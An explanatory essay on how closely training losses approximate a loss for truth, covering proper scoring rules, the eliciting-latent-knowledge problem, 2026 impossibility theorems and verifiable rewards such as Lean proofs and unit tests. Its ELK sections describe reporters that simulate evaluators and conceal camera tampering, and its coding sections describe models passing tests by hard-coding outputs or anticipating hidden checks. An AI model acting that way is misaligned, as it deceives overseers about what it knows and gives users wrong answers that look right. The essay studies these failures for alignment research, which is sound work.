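# How close training methods come to a loss function for truth, and how to use imperfect truth signals

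## What a perfect loss function for truth would have to do

A loss function is a formula that scores a machine-learning model's output with a single number, which is lower for better output. Training adjusts the model to reduce this number. Developers have workable loss functions for predicting text and winning at board games, but not for truth. A loss function for truth would be lowest exactly when an AI system says what is true, or at least what the system itself believes to be true, on any question a person might ask. Developers instead use partial substitutes, including answer keys, human judges, and detectors that read a model's internal state. Measuring how far these fall short requires specifying what a perfect loss function for truth would do.

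### How a loss shapes a model

A language model is a neural network, which does a long series of calculations using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The thousands of intermediate numbers it computes for each token are called activations. To train the network, a program runs it on one example after another. For each example, the program computes the loss, uses calculus to find which direction of change in each weight would reduce it, and moves each weight slightly in that direction. The developer's intentions affect the weights only to the extent that the loss formula captures them.

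Reinforcement learning uses a reward, which is a loss with its sign flipped. The model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer, a grader gives it a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Because only the sign differs, a loss function for truth and a reward for truth are equivalent.

A model's activations may carry information that its output does not. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* describes a search for patterns in the activations that point to the truth even where the model's answer is false or misleading. Researchers read such patterns with a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input. To build the simplest kind, a researcher records the activations for statements already known to be true or false, then fits a weighted sum of them that is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. A developer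 could use this sum as a training signal.

### Truthful answers and honest answers

An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it reports whatever the model assigns the highest probability. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with a football referee who rules on offside using reports from linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When the linesmen are wrong and the referee repeats their call in good faith, his ruling is honest but not truthful. A second referee wrongly believes that his linesmen, whose reports are perfect, have taken bribes. In the paper's example he overrules them, which is also an honest mistake. If he had repeated their report while believing it was false, he would have been truthful but not honest.

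*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that the model making it believes to be false, so a model's lie can also turn out to be true.

Honesty is a more modest target than truthfulness, because even a very capable system will not know everything, but it can always report its best guess. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, honesty and truthfulness are equivalent for an agent that is capable enough and has enough information to identify the right answer.

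A model can be honest only if it has beliefs to report, and philosophers disagree about whether models have beliefs. A workable approach is to specify what would count as evidence of belief. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, examine whether a model uses a claim in related tasks, whether it still affirms the claim when challenged, and whether its activations represent the claim the way they represent ordinary true statements.

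### The four conditions

An ideal truth loss would meet four conditions:

1. Only true answers minimise it (or only honest ones, if honesty is the target).
2. Developers can compute it from what they observe.
3. It still picks out the truth on questions unlike the training ones.
4. It stays accurate when a model is under hard training against it.

The word "only" in condition 1 rules out ties. If a false answer reaches the same minimum loss as the true one, training may settle on either.

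Condition 1 is easy to satisfy on its own. The formula "0 if the answer is true, 1 if it is false" does so, but nobody can evaluate that formula on the questions that matter most. Friedl and colleagues describe an AI system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Someone asks it whether the sun was shining, but the developers have no measurement of sunshine. Sunshine is therefore a latent variable, a fact about the world that the people giving feedback cannot observe, and no training objective of theirs can depend on it directly. A model's beliefs are usually latent in the same sense, so aiming at honesty instead of truth does not avoid the problem of meeting condition 2. Wang and colleagues make the related point that honesty matters most in settings where people cannot easily check it.

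Condition 3 concerns what a model learns from feedback without errors. Suppose a human engineer labels snippets of code as correct or faulty and never makes a mistake on the training set. A model could fit these labels equally well by learning to say whether the code is correct or by learning to say what the engineer would say. The two rules differ only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice. On such code, a model that has learned the second rule, called an evaluation simulator, will give wrong answers that look right.

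The fourth condition applies especially to learned truth signals, which are scores for truth or honesty from a trained component such as a probe or judge model. A lie detector may work well on a model that hasn't been trained against it. But once its score becomes part of the loss, training favours whatever improves the score, including lies the detector misses. Wang and colleagues say that developers might use a good lie detector to train for honesty if it is robust enough to train against.

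A signal that doesn't fully meet all four requirements is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in training because the one that matters can't be measured directly.

### Proper scoring rules and the first condition

For questions with known answers, statisticians dealt with condition 1 decades ago. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) presents the problem as a game against Nature. A forecaster states probabilities, learns the outcome, and receives a penalty that depends on both. The penalty is a proper scoring rule if stating her true beliefs gives her the lowest expected penalty, as calculated from those beliefs. It is strictly proper if every other statement would give her a higher expected penalty.

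The best-known example is the Brier score, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces to a paper by Brier from 1950. Let p be the stated probability that a claim is true, and let y be 1 if it turns out true and 0 if not. The loss is (p − y)². Now suppose the claim is true with probability q. With probability q the loss is (1 − p)², and with probability 1 − q it is p², so the expected loss is

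q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The stated probability p appears only in the first term on the right, a square that is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the expected loss is lowest when p = q. The numbers below compare this loss with a cruder one, the absolute difference between p and y, for a claim with q = 0.7.

| Stated probability | Brier loss if true | Brier loss if false | Expected Brier loss | Expected plain distance |
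|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Even when every label is right, the choice of loss formula affects whether a model learns to report its confidence accurately. A forecaster who believes a claim has a 0.7 probability of being true minimizes her expected Brier score by saying 0.7. If the loss is instead the absolute difference between her forecast and the outcome, she does best to say 1, so a model trained on that loss would learn to overstate its confidence.

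Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, warns medical researchers about two further consequences of the same equation. An error of size e in the stated probability adds only e² to the expected loss, so an error of 0.1 adds 0.01. Even a perfect forecast has an expected loss of q(1 − q), which is 0.21 in the example, because the claim itself is uncertain. A low average loss may therefore mean that a model is good or only that its questions were easy.

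The training data labels each claim but does not include q, and training minimises the average loss over these labelled claims. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) notes that a strictly proper rule then pushes the model's probabilities towards those in the data. If a model cannot tell certain claims apart, and 70% of them are true, it minimises its average loss by giving each a probability of 0.7.

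Language models, though, mostly make plain assertions without attaching a probability to each one. Grading those assertions as right or wrong still gives a model a reason to state its best guess. Friedl and colleagues imagine an infallible video review that checks a referee's every call after the match and rewards him for each correct one. If he thinks offside is 70% likely, calling it earns him 0.7 in expectation and not calling it earns 0.3, so he does best by giving his honest best guess. But this grading doesn't capture how confident he is. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) classes it, under the name zero-one loss, as proper but not strictly proper, because it cannot distinguish between forecasts on the same side of one half.

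It also discourages a model from abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show that when a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, "I don't know" is never the best response, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined are graded this way. They propose choosing a confidence threshold t, stating it in the question, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a model has confidence c in its answer, its expected score for answering is then c − (1 − c)t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so guessing improves the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure.

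No theorem determines what t should be. William James held that knowing the truth and avoiding error are two separate commandments. Treanor writes in *The Proper Work of the Intellect* that most philosophers since have agreed, though he thinks the division is mistaken. He discusses Wayne Riggs's comparison of two factory inspectors, one who ships a single sound widget in a year and one who ships 90,000 sound widgets and 10,000 defective ones. Which inspector did better depends on how much a defective widget costs. Similarly, if a system is allowed to stay silent, the developer has to decide how heavily its truth loss should penalize errors.

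Once that decision is made, the mathematics for checkable questions is solved, and the hard part is getting accurate labels. A strictly proper rule rewards a model for reporting the probability that a claim will be labelled "true". If 70% of claims of a certain kind are true but annotators mark 90% of them true, the Brier loss is lowest at 0.9, and training will move the model there. The proof also assumes that a forecast doesn't affect its outcome, which is false for, say, a public prediction of a bank run. A commenter on *True answers from AI*, an Alignment Forum post, describes avoiding this problem by hiding the model's output whenever developers gather training data.

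The proof does not cover conditions 2 to 4. It applies only to questions that have a label and to forecasters who already care about the score. Friedl and colleagues stress the second limitation. An auctioneer or a weather bureau can keep rewarding honest reports, but a language model in use gets no reward for its answers, so training has to produce honesty that persists without one.

### Next-word prediction as a proper loss for text

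Most of a language model's knowledge comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. This logarithmic score is strictly proper, like the Brier score. When q = 0.7, the expected loss is about 0.61 for a stated probability of 0.7, about 0.69 for 0.5, and infinite for 1.0. Pretraining therefore fully meets condition 1, but only for the question of which word comes next. If seven in ten documents complete a sentence with a popular myth, the best possible predictor gives the myth a probability of 0.7, even though it is false.

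Models trained only on old text show that the loss follows the training text. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a 7.24-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. They measured its loss on short descriptions of 2,344 historical events, the latest from 2025. All the descriptions were accurate, but the loss rose for events after 1913, while a modern model's loss stayed comparatively flat. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a larger model limited to text from before 1931. It could still name the American president of 1936, which Luo and colleagues attribute to later material leaking into the training data.

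Models learn from false text just as well as from true text. Slocum and colleagues had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated a false claim as true, for instance that cakes should be baked at 450°F rather than 350°F. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on the mixture with a pretraining-style loss. For most kinds of claim, the model then acted on the falsehood in practical tasks and defended it in debate. Telling the model that its training had been false and that it should reason from first principles made this only slightly less frequent. Models adopted blatant falsehoods less fully. One trained to hold that gravity follows an inverse cube law applied the law in physics problems, but marked it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. Presumably the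 rest of its training data still had some influence. That influence gives some protection against isolated errors in a corpus, but none against errors repeated throughout it.

Pretraining on a corpus without errors would not be enough to make a model truthful. Kalai and colleagues show this by turning a text generator into a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and an error otherwise. They prove that the model's rate of false output must be at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus two correction terms that are usually small. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn, so the classifier does badly on birthdays that rarely appear in the data. If a fifth of the birthdays in a corpus appear there exactly once, a model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong right after pretraining.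 A model that matched the distribution of the text perfectly would avoid these errors, but training it would take a prohibitive amount of data. A model could also avoid them by answering "I don't know" to everything, but the pretraining loss would penalize that because people rarely write that way.

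## Why feedback on answers cannot guarantee honesty

A developer can grade an answer only if somebody can check it, so the developer has to train the model on questions that people can check and hope that it stays honest on the rest. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu looked for a training method that would justify this hope, a problem they called ELK. They found a way that each method they considered could fail. In 2026 Friedl and colleagues proved theorems that explain part of the difficulty.

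### The diamond and the camera

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that protects a diamond by operating a vault's many sensors and traps. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge those only by the footage.

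A sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake, or feeds a false picture to the camera, can look just as good. But to predict the footage correctly, the predictor must account for the tampering, because the camera may no longer show the room. Information about the tampering is therefore somewhere in its activations, though not in the video it outputs. Extra cameras might catch the tampering, but Christiano and colleagues think relying on them is unwise, because the system would then search for plans that fool those cameras too.

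Their alternative is to add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on scenes in which a weaker AI runs the vault and people can tell what happened. They hope it will still answer honestly when a stronger AI runs the vault and people can't tell.

Whether a network "knows" something is open to dispute, and Christiano and colleagues don't formally define it. They consider only cases that leave little room for argument, in which the question is about a concrete fact, the competing answers differ widely, and the network predicts correctly only because its computations track that fact. Suppose the predictor predicts the footage correctly by calculating that a fake will replace the diamond. If the reporter then answers that the diamond is still there, it is giving a worse answer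 than the network's information allows.

### Two reporters with the same score

Suppose the predictor represents the room by what is at each point in space, while people think of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". One possible reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, finds the diamond's coordinates in the predictor's activations and converts them into the human description. Another possible reporter ignores the coordinates, works out what a person watching the predicted footage would conclude, and gives that as its answer. They call this one the human simulator, and it is an evaluation simulator whose evaluator is a person.

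In every training scene, the person watching reaches the right conclusion, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. A different loss formula would not distinguish them, because the Brier score, the logarithmic score and a plain count of errors all depend only on the answers and the labels.

A toy case makes the point with numbers. Each reporter earns 1 point whenever its answer matches the evaluator's verdict.

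| Training questions | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 100 that the evaluator judges correctly | 100 | 100 |
| The same 100, plus 1 that the evaluator misjudges | 100 | 101 |

The translator and the simulator stay tied however many correctly judged questions are added. A single misjudged question gives the simulator the higher score, because it reproduces the mistake and the translator does not. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) gives the example of a language model trained to answer questions about superstitions, such as what happens when you break a mirror. The rules "tell the truth" and "say what the questioner believes" fit the labels equally well if every label is right, but only the second fits perfectly if one label is wrong. Human raters do make repeated, predictable mistakes, which give the simulator the advantage.

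One remedy is to add scenes that would fool a viewer but whose outcome somebody knows. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to deceive the people watching, and labels the scene herself. In Astral Codex Ten's version, she tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens and labels the scene "gone". A reporter that imitates the viewers gets this scene wrong.

Christiano and colleagues answer that the reporter could simulate a better viewer. If the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could find and the operator exploits one, an ordinary viewer may never think of it, but a reporter could imitate an ideal viewer who checks for all hundred. That reporter would match the operator's labels as well as the direct translator does. It would fail only on tricks that depend on something no human understands, and a human operator cannot put those into the training data.

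AI assistants could teach the operator more, which would let her detect more tricks. But gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, may pick up a fact about the world with far less computation than it takes to explain that fact to people. The predictor would then still use facts that the operator hasn't learned, even if the developers spent their whole budget on teaching her.

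### Penalties on how a reporter works

If the answers cannot separate the two reporters, a developer can add a term to the loss that depends on how a reporter computes its answers:

total loss = loss on answers + λ × penalty,

where λ is a positive number that sets the penalty's weight. Since both reporters have the same loss on answers, training would favour the one with the smaller penalty. Christiano and colleagues test such proposals in a game between a builder, who suggests a method, and a breaker, who tries to describe a situation in which it fails. The breaker's situation has to be possible, but it need not be likely. They set this standard because they fear that a method which works on today's systems could stop working on more capable ones before anyone has time to replace it.

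A penalty on complexity can favor the direct translator over the human simulator, but may stop doing so as the predictor grows. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. The human model has a fixed size, but the dictionary may grow with the predictor. If the predictor works in terms of atoms or quantum fields, even a rule for counting the people in a room could be very long. If the dictionary becomes more complex than the human model, the penalty selects the simulator. Christiano and colleagues concede that the physics example is unrealistic, but add that existing networks already look complicated enough inside for translation to be hard.

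A penalty on computing time relies on a different advantage of the translator, which can look up what the predictor has already worked out about the room, whereas the simulator has to reason through the scene again as a person would. The counterexample is a predictor so large that looking things up is slow, combined with training scenes that a person can reason through quickly. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* presents this counterexample less confidently, because training scenes that demand enough hard reasoning might give the translator a lasting advantage in speed, and it leaves that possibility open for further research.

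"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalizing the reporter for how far into the predictor's computation it has to look. If the predictor works forward in time, an honest reporter can answer "the diamond is gone" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. A reporter that simulates what a human viewer would believe has to wait for the rest of the footage, since a later clue might reveal the theft. The breaker's counterexample is a robber who first tampers with the camera undetectably and only then decides whether to steal the diamond. The tampering settles what people will believe before the diamond's fate is decided. A reporter that answers as soon as either is settled therefore looks less far into the computation than an honest one, and in this case its answer is dishonest.

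Another penalty relies on a translator working for only one predictor. If a developer rearranges the predictor's internal code but leaves its videos unchanged, the translator should produce nonsense, while the simulator, which reads only the videos, should work as before. Astral Codex Ten compares this to testing a supposed translator of Chinese with a recording in Japanese or Klingon, where anyone who "translates" it fluently is faking. The developer therefore gives a reporter a larger penalty the more predictors it works with. But a simulator could store a description of its intended predictor, check for it, and produce nonsense whenever it finds a different one. This is easy when the predictor has a simple description, as a model with very many atoms and a few physical laws would.

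Finally, a developer could compare answers across scenes. If a reporter describes tampering where it is visible but denies it in a nearly identical scene where it is hidden, it is probably predicting what a viewer would believe. A reporter trained against such checks may instead learn to look consistent to whoever applies them. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some consistent false story always exists, though they describe their argument as far from watertight.

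These counterexamples show that no penalty on the list is guaranteed to work, but not that any of them would fail on a real network. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. The Alignment Research Center, which did the 2021 work, followed it with a post on other researchers' proposals and gave one or two counterexamples to each. Friedl and colleagues (2026) offer no solution either.

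### The theorems of 2026

Friedl and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to state the problem. Each diagram has a node for each variable, an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and the probabilities that govern the variables. One node is the agent's decision, here its answer, and another is its reward. In the example of the engineer who labels code, an arrow runs from the code's correctness to the engineer's verdict, and arrows run from the verdict and the model's answer to the reward. When faults become too subtle for the engineer to detect, the arrow from correctness to verdict disappears.

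The authors draw two diagrams of the same situation. A world diagram gives the real probabilities, and a belief diagram gives the probabilities as the agent represents them. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is then honest when, for every other possible answer y′,

P(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ P(Y = y′ | what the agent observes),

with both probabilities taken from the belief diagram.

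Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which truthful and honest answers coincide. What the agent observes must settle the question, so that the world diagram gives the true answer a probability of 1. The referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time does not meet this condition. The agent must also be capable, which here means having low regret across many altered versions of the environment. Regret is the expected reward an agent loses compared with the best possible policy. The referee who imagines that his linesmen took bribes has the information he needs but is not capable in this sense. Earlier work by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt implies that if regret is at most a small number δ, the probabilities in the belief diagram differ from the real ones by at most about kδ, where k is a constant. The agent then gives the true answer a probability of at least 1 − kδ. Once kδ falls below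 one half, no other answer can be as probable, so the honest answer is the true one.

The theorem also requires that the agent's answer affect its reward only directly, not by changing the facts in question, which excludes self-fulfilling predictions. Within these limits, the theorem supports the ordinary practice of rewarding true answers, because the same reward favours honest answers when the agent is capable and well-informed. It does not show how the agent will behave on questions outside the training set.

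Lemma 1 deals with that gap. Suppose the right goal and a wrong goal have the same optimal policies in every training environment but very different ones in some other environment. Suppose also that the training method may return any agent that performs optimally in training. Then it may return an agent that pursues the wrong goal in the other environment. The proof uses an agent that pursues the wrong goal optimally in every environment. In training, its behaviour is also optimal for the right goal, so the method may return it.

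The two main theorems add an evaluator, which may be a person, a program or another model. The agent scores 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every agent that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator and therefore dishonest. A mistake is learnable if the agent can tell from what it observes that the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth.

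Suppose the reporter's information makes it 80% likely that the diamond is gone, but the fake is so good that the evaluator will say "safe" with probability 0.9. Answering "gone" then earns an average reward of 0.1, while answering "safe" earns 0.9. If the evaluator can instead see what happened but presses the wrong button at random one time in ten, the verdict will be "gone" with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so the honest answer still earns more. A few predictable errors are therefore a bigger problem for developers than a larger number of careless ones.

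Theorem 5.2 applies when the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in at least one other environment. "Give the true answer" and "give the evaluator's answer" are then two goals of the kind described in Lemma 1. If the training method does not favor any of the agents that perform optimally in training over the others, it may produce the evaluation simulator. In the toy case, Theorem 5.2 applies to the row where both reporters score 100, and Theorem 5.1 applies to the row where the simulator scores 101.

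### How much the theorems rule out

Theorem 5.2 rules out a guarantee of honesty but does not estimate how likely honesty is. It is consistent with a training method that produces an honest model 999 times in 1,000 or only once in 1,000. A developer choosing between methods needs experiments to learn which rate is closer to the truth. Friedl and colleagues call for such experiments, including studies of how honesty carries over from easy questions to hard ones and tests on models with deliberately hidden knowledge.

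Theorem 5.2 depends mostly on the assumption of indifference. The paper calls a method indifferent between two agents if, "for all the developers know", it may output either, so the theorem is partly a statement about the developers' ignorance. If the method may output any such agent, it follows almost immediately that it may output a bad one. The substantial part is the proof that perfect labels and perfect scores cannot remove that ignorance. The abstract extends the result to any feedback-based training method that depends only on the agent's behaviour, which seems too broad. Two rules with equal loss are not always equally easy for a network to learn, so a method that scores only behaviour may still favour one of them.

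The learner's own bias could still lead it to answer honestly. *Strongly disagree that this reward signal is necessary or sufficient to solve ELK* defends this possibility by examining how reinforcement learning works. Rewards strengthen particular circuits in the part of the network that estimates future reward, and these in turn shape the circuits that choose answers, so a flawed reward does not necessarily produce a policy that exploits the flaw. The argument also limits how far Theorem 5.1 applies in practice, because the theorem assumes an agent that performs optimally. In the toy case, the simulator's advantage is 1 point in 101, and a real model might never learn a separate rule to gain it.

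However, this argument is no reason to expect the bias to favour honesty. The case for the direct translator is that the predictor has already worked out the answer. The case for the simulator is stronger for language models than for the imagined vault, because a model trained on human writing must learn what people tend to say and believe. The essay *For ELK truth is mostly a distraction* describes a "second-hand simulator", a reporter that reuses the predictor's own model of human thinking. A complexity penalty would discourage such a reporter much less than intended.

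The theorems also assume that training judges only behaviour, so they do not rule out methods that read a model's internals. Christiano and colleagues thought in 2021 that some information beyond behaviour was probably necessary, and they tried to use it in their penalties. A probe reads the internals more directly. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* tests probes on models trained to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. But a probe fitted to human labels may pick up what the evaluator would say, so researchers have to show that it tracks the truth when the two differ. The Scientist AI proposal changes the task and treats truth as a hidden variable for the model to infer.

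Developers can also make evaluators better informed. This cannot rule out an evaluation simulator, because Theorem 5.2 requires only one environment in which the evaluator errs, however remote. But it reduces the damage a simulator can do, since a model that simulates an evaluator does no harm to its users if that evaluator is right about everything they will ever ask. The benefit is greatest where checking an answer is possible but takes a lot of time or money, and smallest where no human could understand the answer.

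Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables. Christiano and colleagues treat the failure of this assumption as a central difficulty, because a network's most useful concepts may not match any human ones. Dropping the assumption is unlikely to make feedback-based training succeed, since sharing variables makes the developers' task easier and Theorem 5.2 holds even then. But dropping it puts the encouraging result, Theorem 4.1, at risk, because it is hard even to define an honest answer about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's picture of the world.

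### The objection that truth is the wrong target

*For ELK truth is mostly a distraction* identifies mismatched concepts as the main problem and concludes that researchers should stop aiming at truth. In logic, a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which assigns an object or property to each word. Training a reporter on a teacher's answers amounts to searching for an interpretation of the predictor's activations that makes those answers true. Many interpretations may do so. One might link "diamond" to the activations the predictor uses for eggs, provided the answers in the training set are still true under that interpretation.

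More questions would expose many of these scrambled interpretations. The essay's harder case is a reporter that first works out what the teacher would say, then constructs an interpretation that makes those answers true. Gödel's completeness theorem shows that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has such an interpretation. A reporter can therefore give answers that are true in this sense without conveying anything about the vault.

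The essay argues that rewarding truth in the everyday sense would take too much work, because developers would have to find out what is really happening in the vault, which could mean automating science. It would also defeat the purpose of asking, because a reporter that gives the true answer when the predictor is wrong about the diamond conceals the predictor's mistake. The essay instead favors a reporter that conveys the predictor's beliefs, right or wrong. *ELK Thought Dump* likewise treats semantics, the question of how a belief comes to be about anything, as the central problem of ELK.

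The essay's practical proposal is to train the reporter using analysis by experts in interpretability, the study of how networks work inside. Developers would have the reporter describe one part of the predictor at a time and grade each description against the experts' reading. They would start early in the predictor's training, while it is still simple, and follow each concept as it develops.

Friedl and colleagues already meet part of this objection. They define a solution to ELK as an agent that answers honestly, which is also the essay's target. They use truth because developers need something they can grade against, and Theorem 4.1 gives the conditions under which rewarding true answers amounts to rewarding honest ones. The diamond's owner also cares whether the answers are true, since an honest report of a false belief can still lose her the diamond.

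The theorems also apply to the proposed training, because interpretability experts are evaluators too. If they predictably misread some part of the network, then by Theorem 5.1 the best-scoring reporter repeats their misreading. The essay concedes that the reporter would copy such systematic errors, but argues that the reporter would at least be attending to the predictor's internal structure.

That reply has some merit, because a loss on answers contains no term that refers to the predictor's activations, so it cannot distinguish a reporter that reads them correctly from one that ignores them. Grading the reading itself would add such a term, but the result would then depend on how well people understand networks and on whether human words can express what a network represents. The essay gives the example of someone guarding a lump of jade in 1763, a century before chemists discovered that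 the name covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If a process in the vault turned one into the other and the owner asked whether the jade was still there, "yes" would be an honest answer in her own language, but it would leave out the change that might matter most to her.

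## Rewards checked against known answers

An evaluation simulator does no harm on questions that its evaluator always judges correctly. Developers come closest to this when a program checks each answer against a standard fixed in advance, such as the rules of logic, software tests or a stored answer. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The less often the program accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones, the closer the reward comes to an ideal truth loss.

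### Machine-checked proofs

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs precisely enough that a computer can check every step. It accepts a proof only if each step follows from axioms, definitions or earlier results. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, Lean compares the proof with the stated theorem, whoever wrote the proof. Unless the checker has a bug, a model rewarded for proofs that Lean accepts cannot earn the reward with a persuasive but broken argument, however hard the developer trains it.

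A rejected proof gives much less information than an accepted one, because the statement may still be true and the model may have missed the right argument. To label a statement false, a developer needs a proof of its negation, and for an open problem nobody has a proof in either direction.

Lean's guarantee also covers only the formal statement, which somebody has to translate from ordinary mathematics. Suppose a mathematician asks whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and the translation mistakenly says "every even number that is above 2 and below 2". No such number exists, so the formal statement is trivially true and Lean accepts a proof of it, but the mathematician's question remains open. A model that writes both the statement and the proof could be rewarded for proving a mistranslation like this. A developer can prevent this by setting the statement in advance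 and having people check it, which is usually much less work than checking a long proof.

In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade, each with a Lean proof. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes the company's explanation that the model that found the arguments also formalised them. Even readers who trust Lean completely must therefore still confirm that each formal theorem the model wrote matches the announced one.

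On 6 October, OpenAI made a much larger release of 722 manuscripts about 372 problems, and it withdrew three of them within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised fourteen others to correct problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Lean would reject a proof with an invalid step, but it doesn't check whether the hypotheses are the right ones, so mathematicians still have to judge that.

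By late November about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority without a Lean proof. Coverage may also vary by field. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty number theory manuscripts and found that seven seemed relevant to him and one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

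Formalising a result can take less time than finding it. OpenAI told reporters that its model spent about 88 hours on a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, and another 17 hours on formalisation and verification. Without formalisation, the developer needs a human or AI to judge the proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that research-level proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

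### Unit tests

A unit test runs code on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. This gives developers an easy way to check whether a program does what its task describes. But passing shows only that the code works on the inputs in the test. If a function's tests use just three inputs, a model can pass them by hard-coding the three expected outputs. Correct code can also fail a test that requires something that isn't in the task description.

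OpenAI measured wrongful rejections in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems drawn from real repairs to open-source Python software. The model receives a description of a fault and the unrepaired code, and its solution must pass tests that it cannot see. OpenAI had tried to remove bad problems when it built the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidates. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these problems (about 82).

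In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required the solution to be written in one specific way. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A correct solution that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One task's description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a repair that fixed three. Another 5.1% of the problems had other faults.

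The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited problems that a strong model often failed, and faulty tests are one reason for failing. But even if every problem outside the audit is sound, about 16% of the 500 are faulty. OpenAI recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but then found breaking faults in about 30% of its 731 public tasks, as NeuronFeed reports.

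Using such tests as a reward favours models that can predict what the test writers had in mind. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description does not clearly specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from a later version of the software and noted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. OpenAI presents this as evidence that the model had seen the material in training. It also shows how a model can pass even an automated evaluation by anticipating what it will check.

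### Reference answers and the cost of guessing

For most factual questions, the developer stores a correct answer and compares the model's answer with it. A program can check whether the text is identical or whether two mathematical expressions are equal. When a correct answer can be worded in different ways, developers often use a second language model to decide whether the answers match. Kalai and colleagues warn that these graders sometimes mark a wrong answer as right.

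Even a perfect grader encourages guessing if "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that a model gains by answering only when its confidence is above t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but their formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points from answering, so it does better to abstain. If it is 90% sure, it expects 0.6 points and should answer. The model has to be told the threshold, just as students in some exams are told the penalty. Otherwise a cautious model scores best under some penalties and a less cautious one under others. A model that knows the threshold can do best under all of them by adjusting when it answers.

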